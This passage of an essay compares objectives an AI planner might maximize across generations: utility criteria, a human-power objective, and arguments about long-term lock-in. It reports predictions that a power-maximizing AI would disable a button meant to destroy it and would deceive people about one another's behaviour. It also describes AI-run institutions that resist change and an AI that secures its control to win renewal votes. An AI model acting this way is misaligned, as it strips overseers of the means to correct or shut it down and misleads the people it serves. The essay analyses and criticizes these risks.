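An AI that took over the planning would need its own criterion. Growiec and Prettner compare three things it could maximize: total utility, average utility, or the utility of whoever is worst off at each date. They name the third after Rawls, but it is not maximin across generations, because it compares only people alive at the same time and then sums the discounted results over time.

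The choice between maximizing total and average welfare matters more for an AI than for a government, because a powerful AI might control the size of the population. An AI that maximized the total could create a huge population whose lives were barely worth living, while one that maximized the average could keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing.

Even a good criterion fails if the AI measures utility wrongly. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that counts some of the goods people need and leaves out others, such as fresh water or breathable air. Since supplying the missing goods uses resources and adds nothing to its objective, the AI cuts them to the minimum. It could also count things it should leave out, such as a new drug that gives pleasure and later proves deadly. Discounting, maximin and the mixed criteria all take utility levels as given, so none of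 them protects people from these mistakes.

### An objective based on human power

One response is to avoid measuring utility. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that an AI should protect and increase human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't have to find out which goals people actually have, but it does need a model of how they would behave under each possible goal.

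For each possible goal, the AI estimates the chance that a person would attain it, with a discount for delay. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm to get the person's power. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. Squaring favours reliable options, so four goals that a person has a 50 percent chance of attaining count only as much as one certain goal. The AI then combines everyone's power at each date into a single figure P, giving the most weight to the least powerful people.

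To combine dates, the AI uses the formula

T = −log₂(2^(−aP₀) + β × 2^(−aP₁) + β² × 2^(−aP₂) + …)

where β is the discount factor and a measures aversion to uneven power over time. With β close to 1 and a equal to 1, two periods score as follows:

| Power in the two periods | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.9 |
| 1 and unlimited | 1.0 |
| 2.9 and 5 | 2.6 |

The first two rows have the same average power, but the second scores much lower because of its bad period. Even unlimited power later can't raise that score above 1. The formula therefore acts as a soft minimum. It differs from maximin in the last row, where a large gain in one period outweighs a small sacrifice in the other, so maximizing it need not leave a powerless society powerless.

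The formula handles risk similarly. At the simplest setting, a coin toss between scores of 1 and 5 is worth about 1.9, while a certain score of 3 is worth 3.

Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms leave three ways to combine power across dates: a plain discounted sum, a formula that favours uneven power, and the one above, which favours even power. They choose the last because they want the AI to avoid bad periods, so this part of the objective is a design decision. One of the axioms also requires the AI to prefer power sooner to power later. Ranking histories by T is the same as ranking them by the discounted sum of −2^(−aP), so the objective is still a dictatorship of the present in Chichilnisky's sense.

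The formula also works poorly for comparing histories of different lengths. A history of one period with a power of 3 scores 3, while a history of two such periods scores only 2. An AI that used the formula would favour the shorter history unless its model kept counting people as powerless after their deaths. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population are likely to arise when the AI plans on a very large scale.

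They derive some of the AI's likely behaviour mathematically, in models with one person and a few choices:

- It offers a limited number of options, because people make more mistakes when they have too many.
- It asks for confirmation before acting on an order. If the person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and is patient, it asks once.
- It makes binding promises about its future behaviour, so that people can plan around them.
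- It usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help.

Their other predictions are hypotheses that they have not analysed formally. They expect the AI to follow helpful social norms and usually to divide resources equally. They also expect it to deceive people about one another's behaviour in some situations where accurate beliefs would worsen coordination, and to unintentionally gain more power than the people it helps.

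*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small simulation. A simulated robot and one human shared a grid of cells, with a locked door between the human and a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without knowledge of a person's goal. The simulation included only one human and no later generations, so it couldn't test whether the objective treats people or generations fairly.

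Power differs from welfare, because people can be lonely or in pain despite having many options, or content with few. An AI with this objective has no direct reason to relieve suffering that doesn't reduce people's ability to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham regard power as essential for well-being, which is plausible for people who have very little of it, but they don't show that more power always makes people better off.

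Disabling the destroy button increases human power if the AI's model of the world is right, but if the model is wrong, people lose their last means of stopping the AI. Heitzig and Potham want independent researchers to test the whole approach for failures, including models that are wrong in ways that suit the AI.

### Preserving a goal for millions of years

A mistake in the objective would matter less if people could always correct it later. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that people might not be able to. It concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could allow institutions to pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

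Their argument has three steps. The first is that computers can store a complex goal almost perfectly. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1 percent chance of error, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and among five copies about 0.001 percent. Theorems about error correction support this step, and keeping copies in many places would protect the goal from local disasters.

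The second step is that AI systems could keep pursuing the goal. A learning system's values may drift, so the institution could regularly restart an original copy and ask it to judge what the later versions are doing. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step because nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the intended goal, and because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

The third step is that the institution could defend itself. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together, it could watch potential rivals and prevent them from building competing forces. Finnveden and colleagues think this step is solid, but no theorem or experiment supports it. They argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

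They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could survive even if growth and technological progress stopped. That durability makes a bad criterion more dangerous. If an AI enforced maximin and nobody could overrule it, it would lock a poor society into stagnation.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that lock-in could start before anyone can make it permanent. A world government that could secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects on the future. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive and cause an explosion of new technology.

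No regime or set of values has ever lasted unchanged for long, which seems to count against MacAskill's view. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, and that AI could remove three sources of change: the deaths of rulers, inventions that upset old arrangements, and competition between rival states. The reply shows that past instability needn't continue, but not that these are the only sources of change.

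Finnveden and colleagues raise a different objection to their own view. Institutions that keep thinking about ethics might reach similar conclusions wherever they start. If so, an institution could preserve a mistaken goal only by refusing to investigate some philosophical questions. Finnveden and colleagues hope few would refuse, but an AI whose only aim was to maximize a given criterion would have a reason to refuse, because further thought might lead it to abandon that criterion.

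Stability also has benefits. People may want to protect basic rights permanently, or to prevent anyone from ever locking in something worse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI planner designed this way would enforce the procedure for choosing a criterion without fixing the criterion itself.

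### Temporary commitments

MacAskill proposes a simpler safeguard in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. Major new laws and institutions would expire unless people renewed them, for example after 20 years. Since AI could make society change very quickly, the limit could be set in computation instead of years. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

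MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. He thinks the same approach would suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights to give AIs and how to govern a project to build AGI.

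MacAskill would also delay steps that close off options. Countries could agree not to claim resources in space yet, or could slow AI development to give institutions time to react. Each country would be tempted to break such an agreement and race ahead. He is still somewhat hopeful, because few leaders would want an economy that doubles every six months, and rivals would probably notice if one country sped up. He presents all of these as early ideas, some of which may prove harmful.

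An expiry date works only if people still have the power to enforce it. By MacAskill's argument, a government or an AI with secure control for 20 years could use that time to make sure it wins the renewal vote. A temporary commitment therefore also needs a body that the AI doesn't control and that can shut the AI down or replace it.

A commitment that must be renewed also protects a long plan less well. If an AI needed fresh consent from every generation of the island tribe before the voyage, the tribe could again postpone it forever.
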